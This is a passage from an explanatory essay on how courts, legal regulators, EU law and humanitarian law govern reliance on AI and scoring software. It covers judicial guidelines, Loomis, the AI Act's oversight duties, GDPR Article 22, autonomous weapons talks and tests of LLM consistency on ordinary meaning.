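| Legal research | Not recommended for finding unfamiliar law; may serve as a reminder | Only to find information in a document the judge supplies | Yes, with approved tools and a check against the law reports |
| Summary | Yes, but the judge must read the documents | Yes, if strictly descriptive and fully checked | Not of testimony or submissions; for other documents, the user must read the original |
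| Drafting | May help as a "secondary tool" but not displace reasoning | Not for reasons, nor to polish a draft judgment | May outline or polish a judgment but not compose it |
| Assessing evidence | Cannot replace the judge's own engagement with the evidence | No | No, and it may not sort the evidence either |
| Outcome | No | No | No |

Gujarat's rules are fairly permissive about law and very strict about evidence. Judges there may use software to extract the binding principle from a precedent, but not to put exhibits in order. They may also use AI to improve the language of a draft judgment, which Quebec does not allow. Two Indian researchers writing in the Deccan Herald point to studies in which LLMs lost some of a text's meaning while improving its language and tone. For example, changing "the witness was mistaken" to "the witness was unreliable" may read better, but it turns a finding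 about one answer into a finding about the witness's reliability in general.

The courts also give different reasons for limiting the use of AI. In the 2025 guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises against using AI for legal analysis because current public chatbots don't do it convincingly. That reason concerns ability, whereas Quebec's judges appeal mainly to legitimacy, since they regard judging as an intrinsically human act that requires moral responsibility. An earlier statement by the Supreme Court of Victoria falls between the two. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes the court's explanation that AI plays no part in its decisions because the technology "does not engage in a reasoning process". Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether AI reasons.

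Other courts have set different limits. The Punjab and Haryana High Court told its judicial officers not to use AI tools for writing judgments or even for legal research, according to News Arena India. A trial judge in Punjab may therefore face disciplinary action for research that a colleague in Gujarat could do with an approved tool. iAfrica's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules* describes a circular of 30 November 2026 under which judges may use AI for research, summaries and translation but may not rely on it as an "absolute basis" for a decision. That wording seems to allow partial reliance.

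American federal judges received guidance in July 2025 not to delegate core judicial functions to AI and to verify everything it generates. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, reports that the judiciary never published this guidance and that its content became known through a letter to a senator. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported in November that officials were close to shelving work on binding federal AI rules.

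### Two judges who consulted software

Some courts have had to decide whether a judge's use of AI was acceptable. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, was hearing an appeal about whether a health insurer could charge an autistic child fees for therapy. He asked ChatGPT whether such children were exempt from the fees and whether courts should grant claims like this one. He reproduced its answers in his judgment, which favoured the child.

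Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024 and found no breach of due process. The court reasoned that the judge had used ChatGPT only after reaching and justifying his decision, so the software had not replaced him. It still set out principles for future use, including disclosure of how a judge used the tool, verification of its output and human control. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to prepare guidance.

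The court's test sensibly depends on timing, because an answer that arrives after the decision can't have produced it. But the test is difficult to enforce, because a judgment shows the order in which the reasons are presented, not the order in which the judge reached them. Quebec's guidelines come with an optional checklist for judges, which includes whether they formulated their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of doing so.

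The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of a risk score in sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the score when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because its calculation was a trade secret, and that the judge's use of group statistics had denied him an individual sentence.

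He lost, because the court found that other factors supported his sentence independently. But it restricted what judges could do with the scores and required written warnings in any report that contained one. These had to tell the judge that:

- the company treats its method as a trade secret
- the scores rest on group data
- some studies had questioned whether they rate minority offenders too highly
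- nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population
- its designers had not developed it for sentencing

Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, but they may use it to help decide whether an offender can safely serve a sentence in the community. The distinction is thin, because a judge who keeps low-risk offenders out of prison because of their scores has also used the scores to decide who goes to prison. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling in a separate opinion, writing that a judge could "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. These may be two different states of mind, but an appeal court would have trouble telling them apart in a transcript.

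The warnings are also difficult to apply. A judge who reads that some studies have raised doubts about the scores of minority offenders does not learn how large the error might be or whether it affects the defendant before her. She can discount or ignore the score, but she cannot correct it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked and that few people could answer.

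Draft regulation 20 of the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) would ban risk scoring in all court processes, including decisions on bail and the credibility of witnesses, and no authority could relax the ban. The same regulation would let AI give advisory output on sentencing as long as a judge evaluated it independently. A program could therefore suggest three years in prison but not give a 40% chance of reoffending, even though the suggestion might depend on a similar estimate hidden inside the program. Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 July 2026.

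### What a lawyer's signature covers

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court document certifies that evidence supports its factual claims or is likely to, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous case for changing it. The signer must first have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The Supreme Court has treated this duty as personal, so a lawyer who leaves the check to a trusted colleague is still responsible for it. The rule normally makes the lawyer's firm jointly responsible too.

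The certificate requires an arguable interpretation, not necessarily the best one, so a lawyer may ask an LLM for every plausible reading of "vehicle" and argue for whichever helps her client. Her opponent will argue for another and the judge will choose, but nobody corrects the judge in that way until an appeal. This is a good reason to allow lawyers more freedom than judges in using software for interpretation, but no more freedom in checking whether a case exists. Looking up a citation takes minutes, and it's hard to imagine when skipping that would be reasonable.

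*New Judicial Review Guidance Explained* (Lancefield, 2026) describes a new guide for people who challenge government decisions in England's Administrative Court. The guide similarly requires reasonable care when using AI, particularly in citing authorities and stating legal principles. People who fail to take this care may face costs orders, contempt proceedings or referral to the police. The guide also applies to people without lawyers, who may not have access to the subscription databases they would need to check their citations.

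The American Bar Association (ABA) concluded in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, that how much a lawyer must verify AI output depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts need not read them all if she has compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with her own reading and found them accurate. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators often follow the ABA's model rules.

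How much such a test should reassure her depends on the size of the sample. Suppose she checks 50 of 1,000 contracts and finds no mistakes. A tool that gets 6% of contracts wrong would still produce a clean sample of 50 about one time in twenty, and at that rate the other 950 would contain about 57 bad summaries. She would need about 300 clean checks to be equally confident that the error rate was below 1%. A 1% error rate might be acceptable for finding renewal dates, but much less so if one missed clause could let the other side cancel the whole deal. She would also learn little from a clean sample about unusual contracts, which are the hardest to interpret.

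The ABA's opinion also applies the duty to supervise, so managing lawyers must adopt clear policies on AI and make sure that staff know how to follow them. In 2012, the ABA changed "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance" in the title of its model rule on supervising people who aren't lawyers, and the broader term also fits software. But supervising an LLM differs from supervising a trainee, who usually learns from correction and can explain why she left something out. An LLM may repeat an error that a lawyer has already corrected in an earlier summary.

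In *Using AI for Legal Tasks*, the retired Florida judge Ralph Artigliere argues that checking the output afterwards is necessary but not enough. He thinks a lawyer also has to exercise judgement throughout, from choosing the materials to asking what the output omits, or she will end up reviewing conclusions whose framing she never questioned. This is persuasive for a disputed contract, but that much of a lawyer's attention would be expensive for a simple task such as collecting an unpaid invoice.

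### Garfield.Law

In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law as the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services through AI. The software guides small businesses through recovering debts of up to £10,000 from unpaid invoices. It writes reminders and formal demands, prepares the claim form and can take a case as far as a small claims hearing. At launch, the firm charged £2 for a polite reminder and £50 for documents such as a claim form.

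The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) holds named solicitors accountable for what the firm's system produces and for anything that goes wrong, rather than creating a new category of responsibility. The firm must carry professional insurance like any other. The SRA also looked at how the firm would check quality, protect client information and avoid conflicts of interest. The software may not take a step without the client's approval, and it may not propose case law, which the SRA considered a high risk for large language models.

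The ban on case law removes the most notorious error and keeps the software from doing much of the interpretation that a court might have to do. It suits debt claims because many depend on facts, such as whether the goods arrived and whether anyone paid. It works less well when the customer replies that the goods were not of "satisfactory quality", because somebody then has to decide whether a scratched table meets that standard before advising the client to continue the claim.

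Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, said at its launch that he was checking every output and planned to move to sampling. The firm's prices make sampling almost unavoidable. If a solicitor's time costs £120 an hour, the £2 charged for a letter covers one minute of it and leaves nothing for the software. Sampling is reasonable for reminders, where a client can easily correct a mistake, but riskier for claim forms, where a mistake could lose the case. The SRA's approach makes clear whom a client can complain to, but leaves the firm to decide how many letters a solicitor should read.

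### What full responsibility leaves open

Almost all of these texts allow judges and lawyers to use software but hold them fully and personally responsible for the result. This is useful because it stops them from blaming the supplier when they face someone they have harmed. It's less informative than it sounds, partly because "responsible" means different things for the two professions. A lawyer may have to pay for a mistake through a sanction or a negligence claim. In most countries a litigant can't sue a judge over a wrong decision, so a judge's responsibility usually means that an appeal court may overturn the ruling, in an appeal the losing party pays for, or that the judge faces discipline in serious cases.

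The formula also concentrates responsibility on the last person to sign. Under the guidelines of the Cour supérieure du Québec, nobody may attribute an error to the tool, and the judge answers for every consequence of using it, even though she doesn't control how the supplier trained it or when the supplier will change it. This comes close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The draft from the Supreme Court of India is unusual because it defines AI suppliers as accountable to the court for their systems' accuracy for as long as the systems are in use. Accountability for the decision itself would still rest "exclusively" on the officer who made it.

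A judge may not know that software contributed to her clerk's work, and she can't check an AI summary if she thinks the clerk wrote it. Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* reports that only three of the Canadian courts surveyed said they had rules on how law clerks could use generative AI. Gujarat and England address the problem with modest requirements. Gujarat requires assistants to tell the judge when they use AI, and the English guidance asks judges to discuss its use with their staff.

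The rules also differ in how much checking they require. Quebec requires the judge to verify everything independently against the source. India's draft would require "reasonable care" but let the responsible officer skip verification if she recorded her reasons in writing. It doesn't specify which reasons would be good enough, so a lack of time might qualify. She would remain fully accountable for an output that nobody had checked, so accountability alone guarantees little about the quality of a decision.

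Thorough checking may also cancel out the time an LLM saves. Suppose a judge has a 300-page file and reads a page in two minutes. Reading the file takes her ten hours, while an LLM can summarise it in one minute. The English guidance requires her to read the documents anyway, so the summary might help her find her way around the file but can't save her the ten hours. Quebec's judges warn that the need for checking can wipe out apparent gains in efficiency. Yet the English guidance, the Quebec guidelines and the Gujarat policy neither limit a judge's caseload nor reserve time for checking. If she has only three hours for the file, she can't both follow the English guidance and finish her work.

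### Whether a summary can be purely descriptive

Much of this would matter less if courts could confine software to work that involves no interpretation. That is hardest to do with summarising, which looks clerical and is one of the tasks LLMs do most fluently. The guidelines of the Cour supérieure du Québec distinguish descriptive selection, which reports what somebody said or wrote, and in what order, so that a reader can verify it at the source, from normative selection, which determines what is relevant, decisive or credible. They allow software to help only with descriptive selection.

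Suppose the lamp shop challenges its fine, and the developer who built its website testifies for two hours. He says the clock showed the deadline for next-day delivery. He also mentions that a colleague once asked whether customers might think it was counting down to the end of the sale, and that nobody followed up. An LLM then writes that, according to the developer, the clock showed the delivery deadline. The sentence is accurate, and the judge can find the testimony behind it in the transcript.

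It also omits the colleague's question, which may be the most important part of his testimony. If the legal test is how an average consumer would understand the clock, that question is some evidence that people could misread it. The software could identify the question as important only if it had some idea of what "misleading" means. A one-page summary of two hours of testimony has to leave most of it out, and choosing what to keep requires a judgement of relevance, even when every sentence that remains is descriptive. So Quebec's distinction can apply to the individual sentences of a summary, but probably not to the choice of which to include.

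A judge who compares each sentence of a summary with the transcript will find invented statements, but she won't find missing ones unless she reads the whole transcript. Gujarat's ban on summarising testimony addresses this problem. But the TaxGuru text of the policy allows software to extract the binding principle from a precedent, which raises the same difficulty because it requires deciding which facts mattered to the earlier court.

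Some tasks separate the two better. When a judge lists the events that matter and asks for them in date order, the software only arranges what she has selected. She could also ask for every passage in which a witness mentions the clock. That would give her more to read than a summary, and the search might miss an answer that referred to "the timer". But she would have chosen what to look for, and she would see the colleague's question in the developer's own words.

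## What the law requires of public authorities and military commanders

Outside courts and law firms, there is often no single signatory to whom responsibility can be traced. A letter that cuts a family's housing benefit may carry only an agency's name, and an air strike may involve analysts, a legal adviser, a commander and a pilot. Statutes and treaties therefore assign duties to roles, such as the company that supplies a program or the commander who approves an attack. Some also define how much a person must contribute before a decision stops counting as automated.

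### Court software under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a few uses and sets its strictest requirements for the "high-risk" systems it permits. Annex III lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, and point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law "to a concrete set of facts". Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, justifies this classification by citing their possible effect on the rule of law and the right to a fair trial, and the risks of bias, error and opacity. It also states that a human must still make the final decision.

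The Act therefore treats a program as risky if it helps a judge with interpretation, even when the judge makes the decision.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the decision. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, does preparatory work for an assessment, or looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate or predict something about them.

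The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a European Commission help page, gives examples of court software on both sides of the line. A small change in what a program does can move it across:

| Not high-risk | High-risk, or possibly so |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | Selecting or summarising the key arguments from the transcript (possibly) |
| Searching case law by keyword or area of law | Reading the facts of a case, choosing precedents and suggesting how they apply |
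| Sorting new claims into types, such as contract or inheritance | Recommending whether a claim is admissible, beyond technical checks |
| Assigning cases to judges by specialism and workload | Assessing whether the court has jurisdiction (possibly) |
| Polishing the style of a judge's draft | Drafting the reasons or the decision |

Most of these examples put the boundary close to legal characterisation. A judge who uses a keyword search still decides which precedents resemble her case, but when a program selects precedents based on the facts, its selection already reflects a judgement about which facts matter.

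Summaries are harder to classify. The AI Act Service Desk treats a public case law database that summarises judgments as performing only narrow procedural tasks, but a transcription tool that summarises the arguments at a hearing may become high-risk. Both kinds of summary involve selecting what matters, so the difference may be that anyone can read the published judgment, and the losing side's lawyer has good reason to do so.

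Suppliers can't avoid the high-risk label by dividing a product into harmless parts. For example, a system for repetitive cases may extract and group the facts, find similar past decisions and then suggest text for the judgment. The first function alone might count as preparatory, but the Commission assesses the combination, which is high-risk. A program that recommends whether a claim is admissible is also high-risk, even if a person reviews the recommendation later. The Commission reasons that the recommendation involves a substantive assessment and is too close to the final decision.

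The supplier is the first to assess whether its own product qualifies for an exemption. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover this self-assessment, along with registration, monitoring and protection against circumvention. The term "narrow procedural task" is open to interpretation, and the supplier would save money by reading it broadly.

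Point 8(a) also applies only to courts and dispute resolution bodies. It does not cover the consumer regulator's timer classifier, even if an officer uses the classifier to decide what "misleading" means, much as a judge would. Other parts of Annex III cover particular government uses, including eligibility for public benefits, some police work and asylum applications. But they apply only to AI systems, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. The Act would probably not cover the 90-day test for a partner or the averaging formula behind Australia's Robodebt, although a family can lose its benefit because of a rule-based program as well as an AI system.

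### Suppliers, agencies and overseers

The Act divides duties for a high-risk system between the provider, who develops it or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. The provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and write instructions for use. The deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Public bodies must also assess the system's likely effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

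Both have duties about human oversight. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 then requires the deployer to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

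Suppose a benefits agency buys a program that flags claimants who may be living with an undeclared partner. The supplier has to tell the agency that the program performs poorly on claimants in shared flats, and must provide a way to reject a flag. The agency has to choose an officer who understands housing benefit and let her reject flags without asking her manager. If the program fails because the supplier didn't disclose the weakness, the supplier has breached its duty. If the agency knew about the weakness and never trained the officer, the agency is at fault. This division matches each party's duties to what it controls better than the court rules that make the last signatory answer for everything.

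The provisions are less precise about the oversight itself. The supplier can warn the officer about automation bias, but it can't keep her aware of it all day, and she may not resist it even when she is aware. The Act doesn't say how long she should spend on each flag. "Support" might include enough time, though a court would have to decide that. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but no similar rule applies to a program that drafts a judgment.

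A court or agency can also become a provider under Article 25, even unintentionally, if it changes a general-purpose chatbot's intended purpose so that the chatbot becomes a high-risk system. A court that set up an ordinary chatbot to draft its judges' reasons might have to meet duties designed for a software company, even though it would have little access to the model's training data. It could avoid this by buying a product made for courts, whose supplier would already have accepted those duties.

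A company that breaches the Act's main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a supplier may face a large fine while the agency that misused its product faces none. People affected by a decision may have a right to an explanation of the system's role in it. The Act has no compensation scheme, so they would have to seek compensation under other laws.

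None of these duties for Annex III systems applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that an amending regulation postponing them took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, people who want to challenge an automated decision in the EU mostly have to rely on data protection law.

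### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies to ordinary code as well as AI, so it would cover the 90-day test. It protects only human beings, so a lamp company could not use it, though a sole trader who sells lamps might.

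There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Public agencies usually need the exception for authorisation by law, and some countries limit it by the kind of judgement involved. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. This only roughly matches the distinction between rules and standards, because German courts review in full how agencies apply many vague terms. The agency has no margin of assessment for those terms, so a vague term doesn't by itself rule out automation.

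Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to avoid it by having a person approve whatever the program produces. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a related problem in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that only the lender made decisions.

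The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The ruling avoided a gap that SCHUFA's view would have left, in which the applicant had nobody to ask because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency, which did know, had decided nothing.

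Its reasoning could apply to public bodies that buy risk scores, but it leaves the threshold uncertain. If benefits officers follow a fraud score in 97% of cases, they may be drawing strongly on it, or they may have examined every file and found that the score was usually right. The agreement rate is consistent with both. Measuring how often officers noticed when the score was wrong would be more informative.

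The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rules on solely automated decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, whereas the EU leaves the meaning of "solely" to interpretation. Anyone applying the UK test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. A minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

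Organisations in the UK may generally make significant decisions without a person as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. EU law is stricter and forbids such decisions unless an exception applies.

An officer who approves 200 benefit decisions in a seven-hour day has just over two minutes for each. A British court would have to ask whether her review was meaningful, and in the EU the question would be how strongly she relied on the software, but neither test directly measures whether she would catch a mistake.

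Under both, if her two-minute review is enough involvement, the decision no longer counts as automated and the claimant loses the special safeguards, including the right to demand that a person look again. He might have been better off with no reviewer, because someone would then have had to read his file once he objected. He may still have ordinary appeals, but they tend to be slower.

As of late 2026, Article 22 of the EU regulation has not been amended. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a rewording that, among other changes, would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR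 change on AI data use*, and the two institutions still have to negotiate a final text.

### The commander's judgement

Military commanders must answer some of the hardest questions in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises their main duties in an attack: to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The fullest treaty text on these duties is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

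Distinction can be hard to apply because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Carrying ammunition to a firing position counts as direct participation and selling bread to soldiers doesn't, but lawyers have argued for years about cases in between. Buildings raise a similar problem, because a building is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school used as a command post on Monday may be a school again by Thursday, while a targeting database still lists it as a command post.

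The protocol requires treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt. If a program identifies 1,000 people as fighters, each with an accurate probability of 90%, about 100 of them are civilians. As with the regulator's risk score, the calculation can't determine whether 90% is enough to act on, though better intelligence might make the question unnecessary by showing who these people are.

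Proportionality requires even more judgement. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Imagine a bridge that carries enemy supplies and is also the only way to a hospital. Software may estimate that bombing it would kill 12 civilians at noon or two at night, and how long the supplies would be delayed. But lives and hours of delay have no common unit, and the treaty provides no way to convert one into the other. A programmer who builds a conversion into the software makes the commander's judgement for him, without knowing what bridge or battle it will be applied to.

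Courts judge a commander by what he could reasonably have known at the time. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. Software can add to that information, so the duty to take precautions may sometimes be a reason to use it. If a program can check a target against an up-to-date list of hospitals in seconds, a commander who skips the check may struggle to show that it wasn't feasible.

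Holding a commander criminally responsible for a mistake is harder. Under the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. A commander who trusted a wrong estimate in good faith may have committed no crime. Commanders can also be liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented, but a program can't commit a crime. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe reparations.

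National policy can add requirements. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing and training, and senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. It does not require a person to approve every strike. A person may instead decide to send a weapon into a given area for an hour to attack a given type of target. "Appropriate" is another standard, and the department itself judges whether it has met it.

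The directive is about weapons, but many militaries also use decision-support software that recommends targets for a person to approve or reject. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes compliance with humanitarian law, addressed both in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019). It argued that such systems should serve human decision-makers without replacing them, and that people need enough time to make the judgements the law requires. This is hard to achieve because speed is one of the main reasons for buying the software. An officer who has 30 seconds for each recommended target can check the coordinates but can hardly weigh the military advantage of destroying a bridge against the expected harm to a nearby hospital.

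### Two more years of talks

A commander using an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements earlier. Once activated, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further approval, and as Anews notes, the operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The commander must therefore assess proportionality before knowing the circumstances of the attack, which may change if, for example, a bus arrives in the meantime.

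States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent the last three years on a draft. The December 2025 version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Commenting on a later draft in August, the ICRC (2026) supported specific measures for exercising that control and a ban on using these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The ban follows from the commander's position, because he has to foresee harm in order to weigh it.

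The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, their chair said the agreed elements include a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs.

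States agree less about human judgement than their shared wording suggests. Russia also called human control important, but said that states should choose its form and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. Austria wanted legal clarity to avoid many different national interpretations. States have agreed on a phrase and left its meaning to be settled later, much as legislators do when they write a standard.

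The review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners had hoped the conference would start treaty negotiations, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding prohibitions and controls. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement that a majority of countries supported.

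The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* points out. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, and in October 163 states voted in one of its committees to back a call for negotiations. But a treaty would not bind the leading military powers if they refused to join it. For now, commanders work under current law, which applies to autonomous weapons but has no provisions written for them.

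### Whether people can do what the rules ask

All these arrangements assume that a person with the right powers can notice when software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued, based on his reading of the research, that people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require.

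Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An agency may adopt a program it would otherwise have rejected because having a human reviewer seems to make it safe. When a decision goes wrong, the supplier can say that its product was only advisory, and the agency can blame the officer who approved the decision. The officer is then in the position Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in this case with the support of a statute. The SCHUFA judgment matters here because the Court refused to let the company that produced the score treat the lender's involvement as a complete answer.

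Green proposes institutional oversight rather than simply removing the reviewer. An agency would first have to justify using the program at all and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need democratic approval before going ahead. This process would take time and might delay useful software as well as harmful software. It would also put the burden on the agency, which chose the program and has far more control over it than the officer does.

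Defenders of oversight reply that failures often result from poor arrangements, which agencies can improve. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job, and intentions that fit it. A benefits officer with an override button and a full file meets the first two, but she may still fail if she is exhausted or if her bonus depends on how many cases she closes. Article 14 of the AI Act deals mainly with power and information, while the agency decides her hours and her bonus.

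An agency can also test its reviewers. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. A benefits agency could plant files with known errors among the real ones, making sure that no real claimant was harmed if a reviewer missed an error. If an officer caught only 10 of 50 planted errors, the agency would know her review was inadequate before relying on it to protect anyone. It could then reduce her caseload, redesign the screen or drop the program.

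Testing whether officers notice errors seems a better answer to Green than another clause requiring "meaningful" control, and it would supply the evidence that Green wants from agencies. It works best for factual errors, such as a wrong date of birth or somebody else's payslip. Testing whether an officer would notice a wrong reading of "lives with a partner" is harder because someone must first write the right answers, as they must to count the software's errors of characterisation.

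## How well software performs on interpretive questions

Many tests of software on interpretive questions respond to two opinions that Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, wrote in 2024. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a girl hurt herself on an in-ground trampoline that a contractor had put in her family's garden. The contractor's insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping", and Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of that word. The court decided the case on another ground, but he described the experiment in a concurring opinion, a judge's separate statement of his own reasons. In *United States v. Deleon*, he asked chatbots about "physically restrained". Federal guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robber who restrains a victim, and the question was whether Deleon had done so by threatening someone with a gun.

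Newsom's reason for asking was the models' training data. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) quotes his view that it ranges from novels and dissertations to "gossip rags and comment threads", so a model can predict how ordinary people use words. He first found the idea "positively ludicrous", then moved to a "pretty firm 'maybe'" (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*). He also thought one answer was not enough. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) describes his theory that whatever many answers have in common may be the "common core" of a term's ordinary meaning.

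The American law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had already proposed something similar for contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2023). In one of their examples, an insurer refused to pay a fertiliser firm's burglary claim because the burglars had left tyre marks but no visible tool marks. A judge who relies on her own sense of what "burglary" means to a policyholder is likely to overestimate how many people share it. A survey would correct that error, but surveys take time and money, and an LLM might be a cheap substitute.

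### One question in nine forms

An LLM can replace a survey only if its answers resemble people's and don't change when someone rewords the question slightly. Purushothama and colleagues tested both conditions on 138 short insurance disputes based on real policies. In one, a minor accident damages the GPS in Steve's car, and his policy covers "car accessories". The model must say whether ordinary English speakers would consider him covered. In an earlier study, more than 1,300 Americans had judged the same disputes, about 30 per dispute.

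The researchers asked 15 models about every dispute in nine ways, without changing the facts. They asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and then "no or yes". They also asked whether he was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was covered or a statement that he wasn't, and which of two options was right, with the options listed in either order.

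With the simplest form of the question, three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes. Across all nine forms, answers were consistent in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Random guessing would have produced about eight, since nine tossed coins all land the same way about once in 256 attempts. But most of the models weren't guessing at random. A model that tends to say yes will contradict itself when a "not" is added to the question, and several models had such tendencies.

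GPT-4 did much better than that total suggests. At least seven of its nine answers agreed in 125 of the 138 disputes, although all nine agreed in only five. Some forms of the question were hard to follow, such as one that asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that John was not covered. The researchers accept that people find such sentences difficult too. People in the earlier study answered only one form, so we don't know how often they would have changed their answers between forms. Even without the four most troublesome forms, the models were unanimous on only a third of the items. A party to a lawsuit could exploit this by trying different wordings until one gave the answer it wanted.

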